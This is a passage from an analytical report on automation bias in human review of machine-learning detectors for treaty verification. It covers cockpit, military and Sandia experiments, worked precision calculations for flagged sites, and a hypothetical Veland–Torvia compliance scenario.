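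On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. So people can follow a machine even when they do not rate it especially highly. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka said that people like to take short cuts. She and her colleagues also compared the computer to a member of a team, because people tend to work less hard when they share a task.

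Experienced professionals made similar errors. Aviation Today describes pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco who saw a false message about an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

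In another study of pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that they were likely to "remember" signs that had never appeared if they would have expected to see them. This matters a great deal when another state disputes a compliance judgment. If Veland's analyst accepts the flag on the freeze-drying plant and someone asks her six months later what convinced her, she may sincerely recall a row of cooling units that was not in the picture, so her notes from the day would be better evidence than her memory.

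### Aids that are nearly always right

Students and pilots might learn to check an aid that was often wrong. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) quote this finding in *What is Human in Judgment?* and conclude that a more accurate algorithm makes automation bias more likely.

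A more accurate tool can leave fewer uncaught mistakes even if people become worse at catching them. Suppose Veland's translation software makes 100 mistakes in 2,000 messages and linguists catch 60, leaving 40. A better version makes only ten mistakes, but the linguists have grown used to good translations and catch only three. That leaves seven mistakes instead of 40, though each mistake is now more likely to get through.

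The finding probably applies unevenly to a detector of undeclared sites. In a search like the Missouri group's, where nearly every flag was a false alarm, an analyst soon learns to doubt flags. She would have much less reason to doubt the absence of a flag, because almost no unflagged building is an undeclared site. If people are least careful with the output that is most often right, then errors of omission are the greater danger in this kind of search, and errors of commission are more likely with translations and summaries.

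Lyell and Coiera note that the studies they reviewed report automation bias in very different ways, and that few tested whether it was statistically significant against a control group. They also found the bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to check. An analyst deciding whether a long hall is an enrichment plant is closer to those people than to a student with a joystick, because she has no gauge that would quickly show whether the detector is right.

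A draft by a language model may be even harder to check. The aids in the cockpit experiments gave short instructions, and each was plainly right or wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions language models that cite nonexistent articles and attribute them to real scholars. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers from ChatGPT because so many contained subtle errors. A reader can find such errors only by checking the sources, which is the work the draft was meant to save. If bias increases with the difficulty of checking, as Lyell and Coiera suggest, the cockpit figures may understate the problem for written assessments.

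### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether familiarity with AI protects people from following a machine's wrong advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each person learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft. Part of each aircraft was hidden, and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

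In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion and the participants could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI by combining their factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

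Researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. As predicted, people with middling background scores were the most likely to change their answer after advice from the AI. They had a 25 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest.

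The curve is real but shallow. It counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures how much people relied on the AI rather than whether they relied on it too much, which would be automation bias. Participants had averaged just over 50% in practice, where guessing would have given them 50%. It was therefore quite sensible for them to take advice from what appeared to be an extensively tested algorithm, since they had no way of knowing that its answers were random.

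The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 got full marks on the two factual questions about AI. Better evidence comes from an additional analysis of people who had done badly during practice. When those with little background in AI changed their answers on the algorithm's advice, they ended up right about half the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most background. The latter seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, which is more useful than general scepticism.

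People changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive training. When the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the algorithm to the human.

### A comparison with West Point cadets

Members of the public do not identify aircraft as part of their job, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a few bonus marks. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

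The cadets had more background in AI than the public and were more cautious about it. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than people, and the cadets disagreed. The cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the public. They changed them nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

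The main results cover only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. The published percentages are easy to misread because they are based on different numbers of rounds.

| Measure | Rounds included | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | All easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
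| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, adjusted | Only easier rounds in which the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept own answer when the AI was right ("algorithm aversion") | All easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |

The first row includes rounds in which the AI was right, where nobody could have made an error of commission. The second row excludes those rounds, which roughly doubles both figures. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The cadets made fewer than half as many errors by either measure, and the margins of error in the second row do not overlap.

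The third row is much less reliable than it looks, because its count almost certainly includes people who agreed with the AI before it gave its advice. The row appears to show that both groups rejected good advice almost half the time, and the researchers conclude that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. Each of the 702 members of the public played five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine versions of a round. That makes about 1,560 rounds with advice, very close to the 1,592 in the table. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 524, against 516 in the table. If the researchers had counted only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, the totals would have been much smaller.

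About half of the advice was right, so the 718 and 229 cases make up roughly 90 per cent of the rounds with right advice. Many of those people had presumably already chosen the right answer and kept it. The cadets scored 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the public, so they had fewer wrong answers to correct. The two groups could therefore have differed in how willingly they accepted good advice, despite the nearly identical percentages. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

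The same problem makes errors of commission look rarer than they were, because the AI's wrong advice could only mislead people who had started with the right answer. If people did about as well in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice misled roughly a third of the members of the public who had started with the right answer, and about a tenth of the cadets who had. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage was, if anything, larger than in the published figures.

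The researchers suspect that military education and training with AI helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. Background in AI did not predict errors of commission once the model controlled for group, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier curve. West Point also selects its students, and those who volunteered for the survey may have been more careful than the rest. The public sample came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one American academy.

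The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become part of student life. The researchers argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of identifying wing shapes, but less obviously true of willingness to believe an algorithm. The cadets were students, and nobody taking part was at war, tired or answerable to a commander. Only 20 of the cadets' rounds ended in an error of commission.

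The experiment also did not test errors of omission, since participants had no chance to notice something the AI had not mentioned. In a search through satellite images, such errors are half of the problem and possibly the worse half. The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a tool that an agency had accepted for routine use would presumably be wrong much less often. Cadets who had worked for months with software that was nearly always right might be less able to resist its rare mistakes.

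### Patriot and Aegis

Rules also influence how much soldiers and analysts rely on a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify threats for a person to engage, or fire by themselves unless someone stops them. The two services used these very similar options differently.

Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, and Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement its default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said crews trained with rote drills rather than exercises in judgment. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries twice misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. A review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including how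 the Army operated the system and the design of its displays and software.

In some of these incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, so a soldier had to confirm the target, and did. Formally, a person made the decision, but the crews had learned to react fast and trust the machine. An agency could create the same situation by letting analysts accept a flag with one click while requiring a written reason for rejecting it. Its records would show a human decision on every site, even though the detector had in effect made most of them.

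The Navy relied more on human judgment. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and they can do the work by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty. Yet in July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

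These accidents are a useful warning but weak evidence. The manual dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it cannot show how the Navy had trained that crew, and it may partly reflect lessons from the disaster. The two accounts that Kahn co-wrote also differ on what went wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes a crew that did not seem to recognise what the system displayed, while *What is Human in Judgment?* describes a crew that rejected it. Only a rejection would count as algorithm aversion. Teaching people to trust the machine more would not necessarily stop them from misreading a display under fire.

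Still, the comparison shows why measuring individuals is not enough. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that standing procedures could require officers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Even a cadet with excellent judgment would then have to follow the algorithm when it was wrong.

### Training people and changing the order of work

In *Automation*, Skitka also describes a second experiment, which tested several remedies at once. In it, 144 students flew the same simulated flights, some alone and some in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. During training, some were told that they could check the instructions, others were told that they must, and a third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

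Most of these interventions had no measurable effect. The prompt made no difference, and the order to verify did not significantly reduce errors. Pairs did no better than students who worked alone, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a second person will solve the problem. But the partner in this experiment looked at the same screen at the same time and also had sums to do. A second analyst who studied the image separately, without seeing the detector's score, might do better.

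Teaching students about the two kinds of error made them less likely to follow wrong instructions. Those with the ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59. This took very little effort and cut the number by about a third, but the students still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. The training did not reduce errors of omission.

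*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people used software to choose between job applicants. Participants warned about errors in the system clicked on detailed information about 22 times on average, compared with about 14 times for those made responsible for the decision and 12 for the control group. Behaviour varied so widely within each group that these figures are only suggestive, and more clicks do not guarantee a better decision.

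The weak effect of responsibility matches what Mosier and colleagues found among pilots. Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Putting an analyst's name on an assessment may not make her feel accountable, and that feeling seems to be what matters.

These results qualify an older, more hopeful review. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), which focuses on health care, lists factors that can reduce the bias, including training, an emphasis on accountability, the position of advice on the screen, updating the confidence level shown with the advice, and giving people information instead of a recommendation. Later work is less hopeful. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct computer alerts greatly reduced prescribing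 errors, but that participants still missed errors the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were wrong. It concludes that the remedies tested so far, including those that encourage checking, have had little success.

Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) reviews 35 more recent studies with nearly 20,000 participants. They regard getting users to check the advice themselves as the most promising remedy, and find that explanations from the software are often not enough. They also describe how automation bias combines with confirmation bias. People who are sure of their own view tend to rely too much on a model that agrees with them and too little on one that might correct them. Veland's analysts already suspect Torvia, so they are likely to accept a wrong flag in the mountain valley.

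One way to encourage independent thought is to have people record their own view before they see the machine's. In the aircraft experiments, every participant answered first, and the screen reminded them of their answer before they decided whether to change it. Some still followed wrong advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so the results don't show how much the order helped. The students in the cockpit experiment, who did not answer first, followed wrong instructions far more often, but they were also busy with a joystick and had a different kind of task.

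The method is useful for compliance work even if its effect on accuracy is modest. If Veland's analyst writes "long hall, cooling units, probably food or light industry" before the score of 0.72 appears, a reviewer can later see what she thought without the software and what changed her mind. That record would also guard against the false memories that Mosier and colleagues found.

Agencies could also train analysts on a tool's known failures. Skitka's students learned only that such errors happen. Veland could instead show its staff the warehouses that its detector had mistaken for enrichment plants, and the plants it had missed. This would probably lower their trust in the detector, perhaps by too much, since Romeo and Conti note that a failure, especially the first, can significantly reduce trust. The training would therefore also need to show the detector's successes, in realistic proportion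 to its failures.

Neither method does much to prevent omission errors, because an analyst can't record her own view of an image she never opens, and a course on known failures can include only misses that somebody later discovered.

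## What happened when safeguards tasks were done with an error-prone detector?

Zoe Gastelum, Laura Matzen, Mallory Stites, Kristin Divis and others at Sandia National Laboratories have studied tasks closer to an analyst's search for an undeclared site than sorting aircraft, as the cadets did. They gave people images to search, marked the images as a detector would, and deliberately got some of the marks wrong.

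The researchers simulated the detector by drawing its marks themselves, so they could control how often it was right and which mistakes it made. A real detector might have gone wrong mainly on dark or cluttered images, and then nobody could have told whether the mark or the image had misled people.

### A search for the letter T

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with about 1,400 online workers, who earned $2 each. Participants did a standard psychology task, clicking a button to say whether an image contained a T. Each image showed ten grey shapes on a cloudy grey background. Most were L-like shapes with an off-centre crossbar, and 72 of the 120 images also contained a T, whose crossbar was exactly in the middle. Sandia chose the task because it needs no special knowledge but relies on the same kind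 of visual search as scanning a satellite picture.

In the first experiment, 37 people worked without help. They judged about 80 per cent of the images correctly. They found about 74 per cent of the Ts and rejected about 90 per cent of the images without one.

In the other four experiments, a blue box surrounded the shape that an algorithm had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers warned participants that the boxes could be wrong. A false alarm put a box round an L in an image with no T, and a miss left a T without a box. A combined error put the box round an L when the image contained a T elsewhere.

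The second experiment, with 208 people, varied the aid's accuracy from 50 to 95 per cent. Participants judged 87 per cent of the images correctly with the worst aid and 97 per cent with the best. Even an aid that was wrong half the time seemed to help. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues therefore advise developers of safeguards tools to aim for reasonable accuracy rather than hold out for small improvements.

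The comparison makes the aid look better than it was, though. Many people in the first experiment had clicked at random, so for the second the researchers used only "masters", workers with a record of consistently good results on the site. They could not find enough masters for the last three experiments and went back to ordinary workers, who are the fairer comparison with the first group. The table gives the percentage of images each group got right. The last two rows come from the fourth experiment, where the researchers simply asked one group to categorise every image correctly.

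| Participants | Aid's accuracy | All images | Images with no T (aid, if any, boxed an L) | Images with a T (aid, if any, drew no box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | No aid | 80 | 90 | 74 |
| Masters | 70% | 91 | 94 | 66 |
| Masters | 90% | 96 | 89 | 52 |
| Ordinary workers | 70% | 83 | 41 | 28 |
| Ordinary workers | 90% | 92 | 55 | 30 |

An aid that was right 70 per cent of the time raised ordinary workers' overall accuracy by about three percentage points. But they found fewer than a third of the Ts that the aid missed, compared with roughly three-quarters of the Ts when they worked without it.

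The masters did much better, but they too found fewer of the Ts the detector missed than people with no aid did. They handled false alarms well, probably because checking one meant looking at a single shape. To catch a miss, they had to search the whole image.

Some of the gap between ordinary workers with and without an aid comes from how the researchers cleaned the data. They dropped anyone who failed several attention checks or got fewer than 60 per cent of the images right. This removed more than a third of the people in the first experiment but only about one in eight in the fourth, because a lazy participant in the fourth could pass by following the boxes. Each person also saw only four errors of each kind when the aid was 90 per cent accurate, so the figures in those rows are rough.

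Someone who never looked at the letters and clicked "target present" whenever there was a box would have been right on about 80 per cent of the images with the 70 per cent aid, because a combined error still leads to the right answer. With the 90 per cent aid, the same person would have been right on about 93 per cent. The ordinary workers scored 92 per cent with the better aid, so they added nothing to it, but an agency that looked only at their overall accuracy would have thought they were working very well with it.

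### Looking without finding

The third experiment, with 587 ordinary workers, varied the mix of errors the aid made. When the aid made only false alarms, people rejected between 64 and 78 per cent of them, depending on its accuracy. When it made only misses, people found between 37 and 48 per cent of the missed Ts.

Response times help explain the difference. People who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so they had probably not looked carefully inside the box. With misses, people took about as long when they failed to find the T as when they found it, so they seem to have searched without seeing it. A reminder to check might therefore prevent many errors of commission but few of omission.

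Averages also hide differences between people. Most participants rejected all or nearly all of the false alarms, but in groups of about 30, five people with the 70 per cent aid and 11 with the 90 per cent aid accepted nearly all of them. An agency supervisor might therefore not know that one analyst accepts nearly every false alarm.

With combined errors, some people probably saw a box, clicked "target present" and were right by accident. Veland would make the same kind of mistake if it accused Torvia of enrichment at the fruit plant when the enrichment plant was in the textile mill. Torvia could then invite inspectors to the fruit plant and look falsely accused.

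Sandia's main warning is that people notice fewer of an aid's errors as the aid improves. Gastelum and colleagues report that this held in two experiments, but the later, fuller account by Matzen and colleagues is more mixed. The masters rejected fewer false alarms with the 95 per cent aid than with the 50 per cent one. In the third experiment, however, when all the errors were of one kind, the decline was small enough to be due to chance, and in the fourth and fifth people sometimes rejected more false alarms with the better aid. The warning fits the earlier research that Lyell and Coiera reviewed and is probably right, but these experiments alone do not establish it.

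The mixture of errors had a clearer effect when the aid was 90 per cent accurate. People rejected 89 per cent of the false alarms when these made up two-thirds of the aid's errors, but only 50 per cent when they made up one-third. They also found more of the Ts the aid missed in the first case, 44 per cent against 26, though that difference could be due to chance. Matzen and colleagues think the obvious mistakes kept people alert.

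This is one argument for setting a detector's threshold low. Gastelum and colleagues recommend a low threshold for safeguards because people correct false alarms more easily than misses, and misses are worse. They expect analysts to pass doubtful flags to senior colleagues, who would dismiss the false ones. This may work when false alarms are a modest share of the flags, as they were in the letter task, but not in a search like the Missouri group's.

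### Warnings, scores and shading

The fourth and fifth experiments changed only the last screen of instructions. One group read that the images without a T were the most important and that participants should categorise these correctly whether or not the algorithm was right. With the 70 per cent aid, this group found 51 per cent of the missed Ts, compared with 28 per cent in the group with neutral instructions. With the 90 per cent aid, the figures were 38 and 30 per cent.

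Another group read that the algorithm might miss a T, that this was the most worrying kind of error, and that they should look out for it. They found only about 30 per cent of the missed Ts at every level of accuracy. A general warning to look out for any kind of error helped more, but people who received it still overlooked most of the misses.

The first instruction probably worked because it gave people a task to do on the images with no box. Veland could likewise have its analysts check some unflagged images, though a random sample would almost never include an undeclared site.

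Sandia also tested whether displaying the detector's confidence helps. In *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, Jones, Trumbo and colleagues compared an aid that showed no confidence values with aids whose values were accurate, too high, too low or random. Random values probably did harm. Accurate, inflated and deflated values were probably better than none at keeping people accurate over time, but the accurate ones were no better than the other two. People may have used the values only to tell stronger marks from weaker ones. If so, recalibrating a detector so that marks rated 0.9 are correct nine times in ten would help analysts less than its makers hope, although it would still matter to whoever sets the threshold.

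Researchers disagree about how to draw the marks. Matzen and colleagues used boxes because boxes had worked better than other markings in an earlier letter search. Kneusel and Mozer (2016) observe that human experts typically reject boxes on images, and propose highlighting regions with a strength that reflects the software's confidence. Both may be right, since online workers searching for a T have no professional habits that boxes could disrupt.

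The way software displays a probability can also change what people decide. In *When Does Seeing Become Believing?*, Matzen (2022) describes an experiment in which people imagined living in a cabin threatened by a wildfire. They saw the probability that the cabin would burn and chose whether to stay or leave, with real money at stake. More people left when they saw the probability as a grid of small pictures than when they saw it as numbers. More also left when the pictures were houses rather than plain squares, and when they were scattered at random rather than arranged in order.

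An official in Veland might therefore react more strongly to a hall shaded red on a map than to a score of 0.72. But the cabin experiment cannot predict what she would do, because leaving the cabin was plainly the cautious choice, whereas accusing Torvia and waiting are both risky.

### Cooling towers and nuclear experts

The Sandia team then used a task closer to safeguards, showing participants real photographs and asking whether each contained a cooling tower with the curved shape common at nuclear plants. Gastelum and Shead's model of whether a plant was running had looked for the same towers. Other photographs showed windmills, smokestacks or steam from a source outside the picture. The aid was right 80 per cent of the time and could make the same kinds of error as in the letter search.

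The first participants were online workers, and many of them did badly. In the letter task, correct and incorrect marks together had raised overall accuracy. In this task, the aid lowered accuracy on photographs without a tower, according to *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML*, a 2021 presentation by Gastelum, Divis and colleagues. An L inside a box is easy to recognise as an L, but someone who is unsure what a cooling tower looks like has little reason to overrule the software. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) also found that when a photograph did contain a tower, a misplaced box did less harm than in the letter task.

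The researchers then recruited specialists in the nuclear fuel cycle from Sandia. In *Cognitive Impacts*, Gastelum and colleagues compare how the two groups did with correct marks, incorrect marks and no aid. Correct marks helped both groups, but helped the novices more. Incorrect marks made the novices more likely to be wrong than when they worked alone. The specialists did about as well with incorrect marks as with no marks.

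This is encouraging for agencies and agrees with the West Point experiment, where cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. But Gastelum and colleagues call their work a small case study and do not state how many specialists took part, so it could easily have missed a moderate harm to specialists. The specialists were also colleagues of the researchers and may have tried harder than strangers working for $2.

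The Sandia team's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, adds that novices relied on the aid more than specialists did for the hardest photographs. An agency would most like help with those photographs, and its own specialists may also be unsure about them. For example, an expert on one enrichment design may never have seen another. Gastelum and colleagues expect safeguards staff to act more like novices when assessing unfamiliar technology.

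They recommend different models for users with different levels of experience. For an AI agreement, nearly everyone would start as a novice at recognising a breach, so until specialists exist, the results for the online workers may be the better guide, despite those workers' poor motivation.

*The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* also compares searches for letters and towers, and finds different patterns of mistakes in each. It concludes that developers should test an aid on the task they intend it for, especially when the target is hard to define. Analysts' success with a tower detector would therefore not show that they could cope with a detector of enrichment plants.

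### Secret documents and false confidence

Much compliance work consists of reading, and Sandia has also tested software that helps people judge documents. In the United States, technical experts called derivative classifiers decide whether a document contains secret information by comparing it with an official guide. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) asked such experts to do this with suggestions from software.

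In the first experiment, 14 people read 24 paragraphs about a weapon system, 16 of them secret. Half came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. Correct suggestions made people better at telling secret paragraphs from harmless ones, and wrong suggestions made them worse.

When a machine-learning program wrongly labelled a secret paragraph "unclassified" and supported the label with a score, a list of relevant terms and highlighting in the text, participants' accuracy was 25 per cent lower than on paragraphs with no suggestion. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a different program, which followed rules from the guide, made the same mistake without highlighting anything.

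Stites and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion if it came with more information. That is plausible, but the two programs differed in more than how much information they displayed. For security reasons, the researchers published only percentage changes, so outsiders cannot tell how often these experts were wrong to begin with.

In the second, more realistic experiment, seven people read whole documents, some more than 100 pages long, next to an interactive version of the guide. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on secret documents and cut the time they spent on those they judged correctly by 42 per cent. Wrong suggestions made no clear difference to accuracy, perhaps because the interactive guide gave people a practical way to check them.

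But when people accepted a wrong suggestion about a secret document, they reported more confidence in their answer than when they correctly rejected one. This is a problem for any service whose tradecraft standards ask analysts to state how confident they are. A reviewer who checked only the least confident judgments would look at cases where the analyst had correctly overruled the machine and miss some of the mistakes. Agreement with software may feel like a second opinion, as the order for vacuum pumps did to Veland's analyst.

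The evidence for this is thin. Each person received at most two wrong suggestions, so the finding rests on no more than 14 decisions, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance. They connect it with the danger of rare errors, but errors were not rare in the experiment, where about a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. The finding is a good reason to measure confidence in a larger study before assuming that confident analysts are wrong.

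### Working analysts

None of these studies followed working inspectors or intelligence analysts through real cases. The document experts came closest, but Stites and colleagues warn that the experts' task did not resemble the normal workflow. At work, experts can reread the guide or ask a colleague before they decide, and they would learn over time where the software tends to go wrong.

Some differences suggest that working analysts would do better than the people in the experiments. Analysts know their subject and care about the result. They can also order a sharper image or look for a shipping record, while Sandia's online workers could only look at one image and press one of two buttons. Matzen and colleagues call the workers' weak motivation a major limitation of their study and suggest paying people for each error they find.

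Other differences suggest that analysts would do worse. The whole letter search took around ten minutes without an aid, at about five seconds an image, whereas an analyst may use the same detector every day for years. Participants had no commander waiting for an answer and no government that already suspected the other side. They also did not have to justify overruling the aid, while an analyst whose director has praised the tool in public might have to, and she may find it easier to agree with it.

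The experiments also had no adversary. The researchers arranged the images so that a T without a box was no harder to see than any other T, and people still overlooked many of the unboxed Ts. Torvia's textile mill looks ordinary to both people and software, so an analyst who opened the image would probably miss it too. The figures for missed Ts are therefore probably too low for a state that hides things well. They may be about right for accidental misses, such as the missile site that the Missouri group's software discarded.

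An agency could cheaply repeat the Sandia experiments with its own staff and images, since simulating a detector only requires someone to draw the boxes. It would learn more than any outsider now knows about how its analysts handle wrong flags. Studying analysts at work would be harder, because the agency would often never find out whether an analyst had been right to overrule the detector.

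## Can a human check make up for a detector's false alarms?

In Sandia's letter search, 60 per cent of the images contained a T. But in a real search for breaches, very few sites would be in breach, so most flags can be false even if the detector is accurate. How much of this an analyst can correct depends on how good her judgment is and whether she makes the same mistakes as the detector.

### How many flags are real

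Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, depends on three numbers. The hit rate (h) is the share of real cases the detector flags, the false-alarm rate (f) is the share of innocent cases it flags, and the base rate (b) is the share of all examined cases that are real.

precision = (h × b) ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose Torvia has signed an AI agreement that requires it to declare its data centres. One region has 10,000 industrial sites, and five of them are hidden data centres, a base rate of 0.05 per cent. Veland's detector flags 90 per cent of hidden data centres and 1 per cent of innocent sites.

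- Real flags: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False flags: 9,995 × 0.01 = about 100
- Precision: 4.5 ÷ 104.5 = about 4 per cent

Suppose a detector searches 10,000 sites, five of which are in violation, and flags 90 per cent of the violating sites and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. On average, it will correctly flag 4.5 sites and wrongly flag about 100, so about 96 flags in every 100 are false. An official who hears that the detector wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent sites could easily conclude that a flag is 99 per cent likely to be correct.

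Raising the hit rate to 100 per cent would lift precision only from 4.3 to 4.8 per cent, while halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it. The base rate matters just as much. With 50 hidden data centres, precision would be 31 per cent, and with one it would be under 1 per cent. If Torvia had none, the detector would still raise about 100 false alarms. Veland does not know the base rate, so it cannot calculate its detector's precision in advance.

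### Adding an analyst

Suppose an analyst then examines every flagged site independently, keeping 90 per cent of the real flags and 10 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 4.5 × 0.9 = 4.05 real flags and 100 × 0.1 = 10 false ones, so precision rises to 4.05 ÷ 14.05, or about 29 per cent. This is good enough for deciding where to point a better satellite, but a government that accused Torvia over each remaining site would be wrong about seven times in ten.

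If she instead accepts half of the flags without checking and examines the site properly for the other half, she accepts 2.25 real flags unchecked and keeps 90 per cent of the rest (about 2.03), for a total of about 4.3. She also accepts 50 false flags unchecked and keeps 10 per cent of the rest (5), for a total of 55. Precision falls to 4.3 ÷ 59.3, or about 7 per cent. The 50 per cent rate of unchecked acceptance is an assumption, but the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions.

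The loss also shows in how much more often she keeps real flags than false ones. When she examines every flag, she is nine times as likely to keep a real one as a false one (90 per cent against 10). When she accepts half without looking, she is only 1.7 times as likely (95 per cent against 55). An analyst who accepted every flag, or decided by tossing a coin, would be equally likely to keep either kind, so precision would stay at 4 per cent. The coin-tosser would still reject half of the flags, and might therefore seem conscientious to a supervisor who only counted rejections.

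A supervisor who counted only the real sites that analysts kept would also be misled, because the analyst who accepts half the flags without checking them keeps 95 per cent of the real sites, while her careful colleague keeps 90 per cent.

Even an analyst who never defers to the detector may share its mistakes. The 100 false flags are the innocent Torvian sites that look most like data centres. An analyst who correctly dismisses nine out of ten ordinary factories may dismiss a much smaller share of cold stores with rows of fans outside. Her 10 per cent error rate therefore applies to these sites only if Veland measured it on the detector's own false alarms.

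A human check works much better if people can recognise the target at a glance, as they can with a missile site but not with a hidden AI data centre. In the Missouri group's missile search, the network's precision was under 1 per cent, but more than 90 per cent of the sites reviewers accepted were real.

### Adding a second sensor

Suppose Veland also has a thermal satellite, which marks 90 per cent of hidden data centres and 10 per cent of innocent buildings as unusually warm. Veland keeps a site only if the detector, the analyst and the thermal satellite all flag it.

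If the thermal satellite's mistakes are independent of the detector's and the analyst's, it keeps 3.6 of the 4.05 real flags and one of the ten false ones, and precision rises to 78 per cent. But the ten false flags that got past both the detector and the analyst are probably buildings with a lot of cooling equipment, which tend to be warm. If eight of the ten look warm, precision is only 31 per cent, hardly better than without the satellite. Veland's tests of the thermal sensor on ordinary buildings would still correctly give a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

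| Who or what checks the sites | Real flags left (of 5 hidden sites) | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Detector and independent analyst | 4.05 | 10 | 29% |
| Detector and analyst who accepts half the flags unseen | 4.3 | 55 | 7% |
| Detector, independent analyst and independent thermal satellite | 3.6 | 1 | 78% |
| Detector, independent analyst and thermal satellite that shares their errors | 3.6 | 8 | 31% |

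Each additional check also rejects some real sites. In the last two rows, Veland misses more than a quarter of the hidden data centres, including some that an analyst had reviewed.

The detector also misses one hidden data centre in ten, and no analyst reviews those. Veland could run the thermal satellite over all 10,000 sites and review any site that either the satellite or the detector flags. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss only 1 per cent of hidden data centres (0.1 × 0.1), but the analysts would have to clear about 1,090 false flags instead of 100.

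The misses are probably related, though, because the same owner hides a site from both sensors. Veland could have ten times the work and still miss the textile mill by the port.

### The test-ban organisation's daily lists

Analysts at one treaty organisation already correct a machine's output every day. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air. There were 220 of these stations by August 2025, according to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*. The stations send their recordings to the organisation's International Data Centre (IDC).

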